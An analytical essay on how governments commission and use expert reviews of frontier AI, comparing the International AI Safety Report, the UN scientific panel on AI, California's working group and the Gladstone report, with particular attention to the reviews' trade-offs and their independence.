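California's authors worked as individual scholars, but Bommasani and colleagues write that the co-leads were honoured to "engage with" Newsom and his colleagues. That could mean a few courtesy meetings or detailed discussion of drafts, and the difference matters for this cell. In Gladstone's case, Harris told GZERO that weapons specialists from across the government had "red-teamed" the recommendations, meaning they had looked for weaknesses. Such contact would be expected if the government used the review instrumentally, but the only account of it comes from the contractor. The French members say they reached their conclusions independently, but the government had already set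 the goal.

How a review is disseminated reveals more about its function. In February 2024, three months before the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared, the UK government announced the report's advisers as a "crack team of global talent" and called Bengio one of the godfathers of AI. There were no findings yet, so the publicity could only have been about the people. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, later listed the interim version as "Product 3" in an account of its own work. As Boswell's theory predicts, a new body with an uncertain future has good reason to publicize its work in this way. However, the panel's members also undertook to promote the findings in their own countries, which would help to inform officials there.

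On the day of the veto, Newsom's working group could serve only as a promise. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), his office also released the final version of the group's report. By then, a bill in the Legislature could use it.

The State Department did almost nothing to publicise the Gladstone report. It did not answer several requests for comment from TIME, and it distanced itself from the findings when it spoke to Egan. A department that wanted credit for consulting experts would have publicised the report. The Parekh commission suggests that officials may instead have hoped to use the report and backed away when they saw what was in it. However, Straw had publicly supported Parekh for more than two years, and there is no sign of similar support for the Gladstone report. The cell for France is empty because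 evidence of how the government promoted the findings is missing.

The lack of evidence is the biggest problem when judging whether a government used the review it commissioned. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no recommendations, and no public evidence shows that it changed a British decision. Bommasani and colleagues relied on it, but they did not commission it. In California, the July draft of SB 53 closely followed the experts' reasoning on two points, and when the Governor signed the final law, his office quoted the experts' approval.

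Gladstone's best-known proposals were for Congress, but the bureau could make its own decision about monitoring AI. TIME asked what it had decided and got no answer. Three months later the department told The Washington Times (2024) that the work was "just one of many sources" that it and other agencies "may reference", which is compatible with any outcome. Entering "none" in this cell would be a mistake, because a review can influence a small internal decision without anyone outside hearing of it. In France, the case for investment supported an ambition that the government already had, but the delay before the next phase of its AI strategy makes the score weak.

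Adding up the cells in each column would be misleading because some matter much more than others. On balance, the Gladstone report looks like an attempt at instrumental use with an unknown result. The California report has the best evidence of instrumental use, though it also appears to serve both symbolic functions. The French commission fits substantiating use best, but the evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* scores as legitimising partly because the table has no category for conceptual use, so that score is the least reliable.

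### Three hard cases

The officials involved in a government review may have different purposes, which a single score would hide. A technical team may write the terms of reference, a press office may plan the launch, and a different department may decide what to do with the findings. Conflicting indicators may therefore reflect different officials' purposes. The Gladstone report, for example, addressed a State Department bureau's question about monitoring. When it was published, a White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI, according to Egan. The bureau could have learned from the report while the White House treated it as a publicity problem.

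The remedy is to score each user separately where the evidence allows. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, would get one set of scores for the British institute that helps to produce it and another for, say, a ministry in Chile that has no testing institute. The institute might gain mostly prestige from the report, and the ministry mostly knowledge. Scoring them separately takes longer and leaves more cells empty, but a single score for "governments" would average effects that have little to do with each other.

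A review's function can also change after publication. Parekh's commission would get one score in October 2000 and another after the 2002 white paper, both correct for their dates, so every take-up score needs a date. The latest public evidence for Gladstone's score is from June 2024, and the score would change if an official acted on the report after a serious incident. Later take-up is not evidence of why the government commissioned the review. Critics who called a commission a delaying tactic may have been right about the minister's motive even if a successor later carries out every recommendation.

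An eminent chair is harder to interpret, because a government could sensibly choose the same person for two opposite reasons. A government that wants to understand AI needs someone who can judge technical disputes and persuade busy researchers to contribute, while one that wants to look serious needs someone famous. Bengio meets both needs, so his appointment hardly helps to distinguish between them. Cantle's appointment is more informative because the public had barely heard of him. He brought little prestige, which makes legitimising use less likely, but it remains unclear whether ministers wanted his knowledge or his reliability.

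If appointing an equally capable but unknown chair would mainly have lost the commissioner press coverage, the eminent chair was probably chosen for legitimacy. Bengio controls the scope and wording of his review, which a figurehead wouldn't need to do. This is weak evidence that the British government wanted more than his name, since an eminent scientist may refuse to lend his name without that control. Evidence that officials sought his advice on the substance between editions would be stronger, but outsiders can rarely find out whether they did.

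### What only internal documents could show

Used carefully, the indicators can show that some explanations are unlikely. For example, the State Department is unlikely to have paid for the Gladstone report to impress the public, since it barely acknowledged the result. The indicators can also show that a review had more than one function, as California's did, and help a reader identify which missing fact would matter most. They can't establish a motive or show what a government would have done without the review.

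Internal documents could fill some of the gaps. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the most useful would be the advice to ministers that proposed Bengio, including the names of anyone they considered and rejected, and successive drafts showing the secretariat's edits. For California, they would be the correspondence between Newsom's office and the three leaders before the veto, and the advice Newsom received before signing SB 53. If his advisers gave the experts' support as a reason to sign, the report had more influence than the text of the law suggests. For France, early drafts of the commission's terms of reference might show whether ministers had already chosen the investments they wanted. For Gladstone, a memo recording whether the bureau added AI to its list, and why, would be more informative than the press coverage.

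Internal documents about a review need some caution, because officials who expect disclosure write with that in mind, and the frankest conversations about why a minister wants a review may leave no record. A memo written before the findings arrived is still better evidence of motive than an interview given years later, because its author could not know how the review would turn out.

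## Where the functions conflict

Several of the AI reviews seem to have had more than one function, and a feature that helps a review with one function can make it worse at another. For example, a minister who wants expert backing for a decision would like the experts to agree, while an official trying to understand the problem needs to know where they disagree.

### Three conditions for a useful assessment

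The best-known account of these tensions, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), comes from environmental research. It examines why decision-makers ignore so much scientific advice and concludes that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to have an effect. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is credible if the user finds the science plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if the user sees the process as unbiased and fair, and believes that the experts considered the interests and circumstances of everyone concerned.

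Legitimacy in this sense differs from the approval that Boswell thinks organisations seek. A government can win approval at home with a review whose process others consider unfair. Cash and colleagues also treat credibility as an audience's perception of the findings, rather than whether the findings deserve belief. Few users can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part and which organisation was responsible.

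The evidence came from a review of earlier research, workshops with scientists and officials, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers depended on an aquifer that users across the region were depleting. The local water district and the county's agricultural adviser brought farmers, state managers and scientists together to build a computer model of the aquifer. The farmers and managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists put their work through peer review, and the district's technicians supplied readings from local wells. In parts of Texas nobody acted as an intermediary, and by the late 1990s some districts that were ready to restrict pumping lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

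Cash and colleagues argue that falling short on any one attribute can make an assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that its intended readers had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, participants from developing countries questioned the process because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

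Improving one attribute can damage another. Officials who help plan an assessment make its questions more relevant, but their involvement may lead readers to suspect that politics has influenced the science. The attributes can also reinforce each other. In Nebraska, local data made the model more relevant and more believable to farmers. Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing the attributes.

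This evidence is only suggestive. Nebraska and Texas differ in more than the presence of an intermediary, and anyone who already knows that officials ignored an assessment can easily conclude that it lacked salience. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later journal version of the argument, drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. More cases help, but they don't remove the problem of judging the attributes after the outcome is known.

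Another criticism is that the three conditions mainly reflect scientists' perspective. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* argues this from over seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management, who cared more about whether advice was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. Applicability and timing are already part of salience as Cash and colleagues define it, so the interviews mostly suggest that salience matters more to officials than credibility or legitimacy.

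In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (2014), Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues thought that scholars had accepted these three conditions but paid too little attention to the trade-offs between them. They identified four major potential trade-offs in bodies that advise on biodiversity. Reviews of frontier AI also face at least four, and each forces a choice between functions.

### Informing and guiding

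The UK government's published procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* state that its editions "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that their advisory panel does not endorse any regulatory approach. Similarly, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

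There are good reasons for the rule against policy recommendations. The roughly thirty governments that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* disagree about regulation, so a recommendation would give some of them a reason to leave or to fight over the text. Experts on AI also have no special authority on how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, likewise said in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* that policymakers could use the report as a guide and "then decide what rules and regulations to apply". The rule also protects the findings, because people who dislike a proposal have a reason to attack the evidence printed beside it.

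A review that only describes risks is less relevant to a legislator with a bill to finish, because it contains no advice on what the bill should say. California's working group influenced the July draft of SB 53 because its advice was specific enough for Wiener's staff to use.

Critics can also argue that the rule doesn't make the reviews neutral. It stops experts from recommending a policy, but they still choose which problems ministers will read about. Bengio says the 2026 edition is limited to risks at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and because other bodies cover the rest. Both reasons are sensible, but they are still judgements about what deserves a government's attention. That edition has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on privacy.

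In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers from Umeå University in Sweden, say it is unclear why the UN panel gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk while treating the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They add that this emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The contents of the panel's report only partly support this criticism. Of the eight headings in the main chapter on evidence, three concern frontier models or AI agents, and the others cover subjects such as neglected languages, unequal capacity between countries and children's rights. The critics have a stronger case when they ask how the panel ranked its topics. The members say that they focus on "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities, and readers have good reason to want to know how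 they chose them.

Description can also turn into advice unintentionally. The UN panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI serve more languages and cultures. It adds that national safety institutes may help countries build capacity, and that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help pay for AI development. The statement about investment is a recommendation, and the other two are close to being recommendations.

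Politicians can supply whatever advice the experts leave out. When António Guterres launched the preliminary report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The rule leaves such judgements to people like him, but a listener could easily mistake his conclusion for the panel's. The panel can hardly correct that mistake without entering the policy debate itself.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke calls experts who hide their advocacy behind a façade of science "stealth issue advocates". He accepts open advocacy, in which experts argue for the policy they prefer. His alternative is the "honest broker", who sets out the available choices and their consequences and leaves the decision to others. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes his definition of this role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope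 of choice". Advocates try to narrow that scope. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* gives the example of the climate scientist James Hansen, who says solving the climate crisis requires nuclear power. An honest broker would present nuclear power alongside the alternatives.

According to the same article, honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals, probably because one person rarely has the range to present every option fairly. Pielke thinks they are sometimes unnecessary, since advocacy groups may together cover all the options. He finds them more useful when politics is deadlocked or a decision requires highly specialised knowledge. Decisions about frontier AI require such knowledge.

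The UN panel has already done some of this work in a table comparing four ways of developing AI, from fully proprietary models to fully open development. For each, the table lists what outsiders receive, how much control they have, and how far the developer can limit misuse. Developers can do the most to limit misuse when a model is proprietary, though the panel calls even that insufficient, and they can do almost nothing once they have released the weights. Outsiders gain control as development becomes more open. A minister can see this trade-off without being told which side to prefer, and experts could compare licensing, disclosure and audits in the same way.

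Honest brokers still have to decide which options to include. Omitting Gladstone's proposed ban on training the largest models would steer readers away from it, while including it may make the ban look more practical than it is. Even well-intentioned panels can be accused of steering. Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. But a panel can act as an honest broker under a rule against recommendations, and a list of options is more useful to officials than a description of risks. If the panel also explained how it chose its topics and options, readers could at least see where it might have steered them.

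### Control and authority

A government usually gains the most authority from a review it does not control. If ministers could have edited the text, their opponents will suspect that they did. But independent experts may embarrass the government, as Jack Straw found with the Parekh commission. A government that wants to learn should accept this risk, because unwelcome findings may be the ones it most needs, but a government that wants support for a policy has more to lose from them.

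The British government accepted the risk of giving up its say over the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*. In return, it could present other countries with something more persuasive than a British position paper. In his foreword to the interim version, Bengio writes that it was important to him that the government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

The IPCC handles the problem by dividing the work. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts are responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports. Tucker and colleagues note that governments approve the summary line by line. This gives the text unusual authority, because a government that has agreed to every line can't easily disown the conclusions later.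 It also means that governments have negotiated the part most officials read. Tucker and colleagues consider this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, and Oweke says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The same question divided governments when they negotiated the UN panel on AI. Oweke, now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. This is one negotiator's account, but he openly says that his own side wanted more government involvement.

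The work of Cash and colleagues suggests that the developing countries in this dispute were worried about legitimacy rather than defending political interference in science. A country with few AI researchers may reasonably fear that "independent experts" will mean experts from richer countries, who study richer countries' problems. A formal role for its government is one way to get its concerns onto the agenda. Rich countries need such a role less, because their universities and companies already produce much of the research that a panel will read.

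Governments ended up with a vague resolution, which Oweke attributes to political expediency. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules. The UN panel has no plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the procedures themselves. The experts therefore have some of their freedom because governments failed to agree. They used it to write, among other things, that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. Those governments would probably have asked for softer wording if they had been approving the text line by line. But no government has committed itself to the finding. Tucker and colleagues think it unclear whether states will filter the panel's later work, although the members say they had full discretion over the preliminary report.

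Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to give governments a say without giving each of them a veto. They wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative during the negotiations. Under their plan, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states to approve the experts' annual report. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but the experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, which would take 27 states if all 40 voted. This would prevent a few governments from holding up a sentence, as they can at the IPCC, which works by consensus.

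The proposal's weak point is the power to amend. Oweke's bloc contains 134 of the UN's 193 members (69 per cent). If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, just enough to rewrite a scientific finding. A group that large would seldom agree on a technical question, and Morse and colleagues also wanted a norm that the leading AI countries would have seats. Still, governments could keep the footnotes but drop the power to amend. They could then object visibly without altering what the experts had written. The main loss would be the stronger commitment that comes from approving a text.

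### Consensus and disagreement

A minister can dismiss a warning from one expert more easily than the same warning from forty. Cash and colleagues observe that people who dislike an assessment's implications will use any public dispute among the experts to cast doubt on it. A commissioner that wants backing for a decision therefore has reason to prefer a unanimous report. But an official who must decide how much to spend on a risk needs to know how many of the forty experts doubt it, and why.

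The UN panel's mandate requires it to document both consensus and disagreement. Its members state that the preliminary report represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures the disputes the panel exists to make visible. An official can't tell from that statement whether a member doubted one figure about farming or the whole account of loss of control.

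The panel's passage on employment shows how a review can obscure a dispute. It cites evidence that employment has fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies might also differ in their methods or in the workers they cover, in which case economists could still disagree about whether AI has reduced employment at all. The members had little time to explore such questions because they first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July.

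The *International AI Safety Report* has more explicit rules on disagreement. Its procedures require the authors to say where experts agree, and where and why they do not. They also let members of the advisory panel record their objections in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report only, but its July 2025 notice still allows for dissent.

The interim version applied the rule. Its summary says that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". On a page near the end headed "Differing views", Seoighe objected that the tone was excessively negative and that the text had omissions. After the first full edition came out, he explained to Silicon Republic why it concentrated on what could go wrong. He may still have disliked the tone, but he had evidently stayed with the project after his dissent was published. This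 is one mild case, and a dispute over whether AI could escape human control might be harder to contain.

The rule also has gaps. It gives a right of dissent to members of the advisory panel, whom governments and international organisations nominated, but does not cover the writers and senior advisers, who may know the technical disputes better. It also depends on a member being willing to object by name. A minister who reads only the three-page summary will not see a dissenting note at the back of the report.

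Morse and colleagues suggested that the UN's experts adopt a norm of including "all credible positions" in the main text. This would speed up drafting, because the experts wouldn't have to settle their disagreements before publication, and it would show officials how uncertain the subject is. But two positions presented side by side may look equally well supported even if 38 experts hold one and two hold the other. Someone must also decide which positions count as credible. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its method for handling minority views, which would help with both problems, though stating roughly how many members hold each view would help more.

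When experts disagree, the most useful thing to report is why. According to the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, experts often differ about risks because they have different expectations about how quickly AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well those measures will work. Suppose one expert is relaxed about AI-assisted cyberattacks because she assumes that governments will impose strong safeguards, while another is worried because he assumes they won't. Both think that safeguards matter a great deal, but a summary would describe them as divided over the risk, and a minister might decide to wait until they agreed.

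### Speed and rigour

Experts need time to find and weigh evidence and correct each other's mistakes, and the evidence gets older in the meantime. This worsens the evidence dilemma, in which governments must choose between acting on thin evidence and acting too late, because the evidence they have may also be out of date. Reading the existing research more carefully cannot remove the dilemma, because the missing evidence does not exist yet. The UN panel's version of the dilemma emphasizes the risks of waiting more than the risks of acting too soon, so it fits Guterres's advice not to wait better than the version by Bengio and colleagues does.

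Established scientific panels were designed for a slower pace. Oweke gives the IPCC's assessment cycle as six to seven years. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, takes three. These cycles allow extensive review of drafts and suit subjects in which three-year-old findings are usually still roughly true. The UN panel on AI must report every year, and it can publish thematic briefs in between, with less scientific scrutiny.

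Delay can cause a review's evidence to understate what AI agents can do. Researchers often measure agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a person would need for the same work. If that length doubles every *d* months, evidence that is *t* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, evidence six months old understates the length by a factor of about 2.8, and evidence a year old understates it by a factor of eight.

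| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 5.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 147 times | 35 times |

The doubling time is quite uncertain. The UN panel cites a study that puts it between four and seven months for certain software tasks. Narayan's figure of five months was for cyber tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This more than threefold increase implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

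These estimates also depend on which tasks the testers choose and how often a system must succeed. Software is easier to score than most work, and progress on other kinds of work may be slower. Tucker and colleagues point out that forecasts of this kind rely on evidence from developers or people close to them, even though the panel warns about developers' assessments of their own products. The trend could also end. The row for three years is best read as a sign that nobody can extrapolate that far, since 512 times half an hour is more than six weeks of full-time work.

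The calculation covers only task length, and an agent that can work alone for eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as harmful. Many findings, such as the reasons why safeguards fail, also go out of date much more slowly. But the effect is large enough to matter even on cautious assumptions. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used evidence from before December 2025, which will be at least 14 months old by February 2027, a year after publication. The report's figures for task length would then be too low by a factor of four if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of eleven if it is four months.

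Faster publication also has drawbacks. Under the procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*, authors may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves so quickly, but are asked to use only "high-quality sources". This compromise is reasonable, but it leaves more to the authors' judgement. A hurried brief can also do more damage than a hurried article by a single researcher, since officials may trust it because of the panel's name.

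No single timetable suits every kind of finding, and the more promising schemes combine several. The *International AI Safety Report* now publishes shorter updates between its yearly editions. Morse and colleagues proposed that each of the UN panel's working groups publish a report and then an update six months later, and that the experts draw on both for the annual report. They also proposed releasing the groups' work first as preliminary drafts, so that officials would not have to wait for the final text. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report should be ready for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. A yearly cycle is probably adequate for definitions, explanations of how safeguards work and the causes of disagreement. Test results and reports of incidents need to be published sooner, even if fewer people have checked them.

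Governments can also shorten the delay before a review begins. The UN panel lists ways to get evidence sooner, including incident reports and monitoring AI systems after release. Reviewers could then use a steady supply of data instead of waiting for academic studies. The panel notes that developers currently have no common standard for analysing how people use their systems while protecting privacy.

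Officials can allow for the age of a slow review if they know the date of its newest evidence, because old evidence will usually understate AI's capabilities as long as AI keeps improving. Bengio helped readers make this correction for one model when he added his note about o3 to the January 2025 edition. Every edition could include the date of its latest evidence beside its main findings on capabilities, and mark which of them are likely to go out of date first.

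## What independence means and how it is tested

Independence means that reviewers are free from control by parties with a stake in the conclusion. It affects how much anyone can learn from a review, because a verdict alone doesn't show how likely the reviewers were to reach it regardless of the evidence. This makes reviewers' interests harder to correct for than old evidence, which readers can allow for if they know its date.

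### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a risk from frontier AI is serious. A minister picks authors who tend to raise the alarm. They would call the risk serious 95% of the time if it is, and 80% of the time if it isn't. An open panel, whose members the minister did not choose, would call it serious 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical risks, of which 300 are serious.

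| | Hand-picked authors | Open panel |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risks they call serious | 285 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Other risks they call serious | 560 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| Chance that a risk is serious after a "serious" verdict | 285 ÷ 845 = 34% | 240 ÷ 380 = 63% |
| Chance that a risk is serious after a "not serious" verdict | 15 ÷ 155 = 10% | 60 ÷ 620 = 10% |

The hand-picked authors call 845 of the 1,000 risks serious and are right about 285 of them, so their warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a risk is serious only from 30% to about 34%. The open panel's warning should raise it to about 63%. The hand-picked authors miss fewer serious risks, but they warn so often that their warning is weak evidence that a risk is serious.

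A "not serious" verdict lowers the estimate to about 10% whichever group gives it. The two figures match exactly only because of the rates chosen here, but in general a finding that goes against the authors' known leanings can deserve as much belief as an independent panel's, while one that fits those leanings deserves much less. Findings against their leanings are rare, since the hand-picked authors would judge only 155 of the 1,000 risks not serious, compared with 620 for the open panel.

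Readers often can't tell which kind of panel they have. A reader who thought the two equally likely would use the average of their rates, 87.5% and 50%, and a warning would raise that reader's estimate to about 43%. An open panel that can't show it is open therefore loses more than half of its effect on this reader. Experts thus have a good reason to publish their interests even when nobody suspects them of anything.

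### Three kinds of independence

A review of frontier AI needs to be independent of its commissioner, which may have a policy to defend, and of AI companies, whose products it assesses. It also needs some independence from any single school of thought, whose members share assumptions about which risks matter. Some researchers concentrate on loss of control, for example, and others on discrimination by systems already in use. Even without instructions from anyone, members of one school may leave out a question because it doesn't occur to them.

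Influence can reach a review through at least six channels.

| Channel | The commissioner | AI companies | A single school of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Ministers choose sympathetic experts | Company staff or paid advisers become authors | The chair recruits people who share his assumptions |
| Money | Ministers can withhold funds | Companies, or donors who invest in them, pay for the work | Authors' research grants depend on a risk seeming important |
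| Agenda | Officials leave out awkward questions | Companies press for a narrow scope | Authors give most space to what they study |
| Secretariat | Civil servants help to draft the text | Companies lend staff | Staff come from one institute |
| Access to evidence | Officials share only convenient findings | Companies decide which test results to release | Authors cite the work they already know |
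| Control of publication | Ministers edit or delay the report | Companies object to disclosing certain facts | The chair settles disputes over wording |

Protecting a review from one kind of influence can increase another. Giving the chair the final say over the text keeps ministers from controlling it, but also gives the chair's school of thought an advantage. Barring company staff from the panel can also favor one school of thought if the remaining members all come from the same academic circles.

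### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The two reviews cover many of the same topics but have different protections for their independence.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. It asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, whom the Assembly would then appoint for three years. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The members later elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair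 from a developed country and one from a developing country.

No single government could fill this panel with its allies, although the Secretary-General had considerable power over the list. The limit on nationality is also weaker than it looks. Two members are American, but the biographies in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show that eight hold posts at universities in the United States. Hoda Heidari, for example, is listed under Iran but works at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. A list of nationalities therefore exaggerates the range of places where members work, though her post doesn't make her a representative of American interests.

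Britain chose Bengio as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, but governments otherwise nominate only its advisory panel. At least a dozen of the nominees on the UK government's list of July 2025 worked for ministries or public agencies. Britain's nominee was the chief scientific adviser at the department responsible for AI. The list also included company executives, such as Japan's nominee, Sony's chief technology officer.

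The United States had left the advisory panel by the 2026 edition, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl still counted 29 nations that had nominated advisers, including countries as politically different as China, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings. The report was published without American participation, which shows that a government can't block it by leaving.

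The UN panel has closer ties to technology companies. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Two other members also have company ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own language models, and Román Orús is a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Neznamov also has ties to government as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

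Some of the same people work on both reviews. Besides Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran sits on the UN panel and was India's nominee to the other review's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee. This overlap reduces how much a reader learns when the two reviews agree. In the worked example, a second open panel that independently gave the same warning would raise the estimate from 63% to 87%, while one bound to copy the first would leave it at 63%. The UN panel is somewhere in between, since most of its members have no role in the other review.

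The General Assembly gave the UN panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which had to be public. In the preliminary report of July 2026, the United Nations names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them, but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions.

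British public money supports the *International AI Safety Report*, and some of it goes to Mila, an institute founded by the report's chair, Bengio. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an article on a personal blog, that the British government gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition. The first reason the government gave was its relationship with Bengio as chair. The arrangement gives Mila a financial reason to stay on good terms with the government whose review Bengio leads, although a direct award is easy to defend because Mila supplies part of the secretariat and no other institute could offer the same chair.

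The UN panel depends less on a single funder, but it is easier to tell who pays for the British-backed review. Neither arrangement shows that money affected a finding. Bengio was warning about catastrophic risk before the contract, so the payment can't explain his view.

Governments limited the UN panel's agenda to non-military AI, which leaves a large gap in its assessment of AI's risks. Within that limit, the members choose the subjects of their thematic briefs. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 2027–28 session, before the first members finish their terms. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have a reason not to antagonise too many governments before then.

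Bengio has more control over the *International AI Safety Report*, because the published procedures give him the final decision on scope. This protects the report well from the commissioner's influence, but not from the dominance of a single school of thought. A chair who has spent years studying loss of control over AI may more readily see why that subject deserves a section than why, for example, privacy does.

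**Secretariat.** The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the UN panel's work, as the panel's FAQ states. Oweke, a former negotiator, recalls that governments were unwilling to give the office this role and preferred to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support using "system-wide capacities", including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The two accounts are compatible because the resolution neither named the digital office nor ruled it out.

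The preliminary report names 21 secretariat staff. Nine, including Gill, come from the digital office and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The other three, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing, and report to the panel on content. This arrangement separates the drafting from the digital office, which has the strongest interest in the panel's success. The separation is incomplete because the digital office still raises the money and presents the results to the press.

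The procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* do not include a separate reporting line like this, although most of the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked for the commissioning government, at the UK AI Security Institute. In this respect the UN panel is better protected from its commissioner, at least on paper.

Neither review can force a company to hand over test results. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, and dpa-AFX reported that António Guterres encouraged specialists from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it. The British institute's staff, who test some models before release, can help interpret public evidence for the *International AI Safety Report*, but they may be unable to disclose what they learn from testing.

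UN panel members are formally "experts on mission", a status under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Outsiders can't easily check whether members keep this promise, but it gives members a reason to refuse if an official tries to instruct them. The panel's findings need no UN approval, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers similar discretion, so the two reviews are about equally independent in their final wording.

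### The criticism from Umeå

On 8 July 2026, a week after the preliminary report appeared, the Umeå researchers argued that the UN panel had not shown itself to be independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They treated independence from industry and independence from states as separate matters, and thought the panel had failed to explain either. They accepted that the missing information was "not evidence of capture", but did not think the public should have to take the members' independence on trust.

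They wanted every member's interests published individually, and the amount and conditions of each donation disclosed. They also proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with recusal rules barring members from decisions that affect their own interests. Donors would pay into a common pool so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work. They also wanted a clear barrier between the scientists and the secretariat.

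They are right about the donations and the missing declarations, but they go too far in claiming that neither the report nor the documents on the panel's organisation address independence. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and to keep doing so after appointment. The preliminary report describes the promise to refuse instructions and the separate reporting line for drafting staff. A narrower but important gap remains, because the UN General Assembly required donations to be public but not members' declarations, and it did not specify who should examine the declarations or what should happen if they reveal a conflict.

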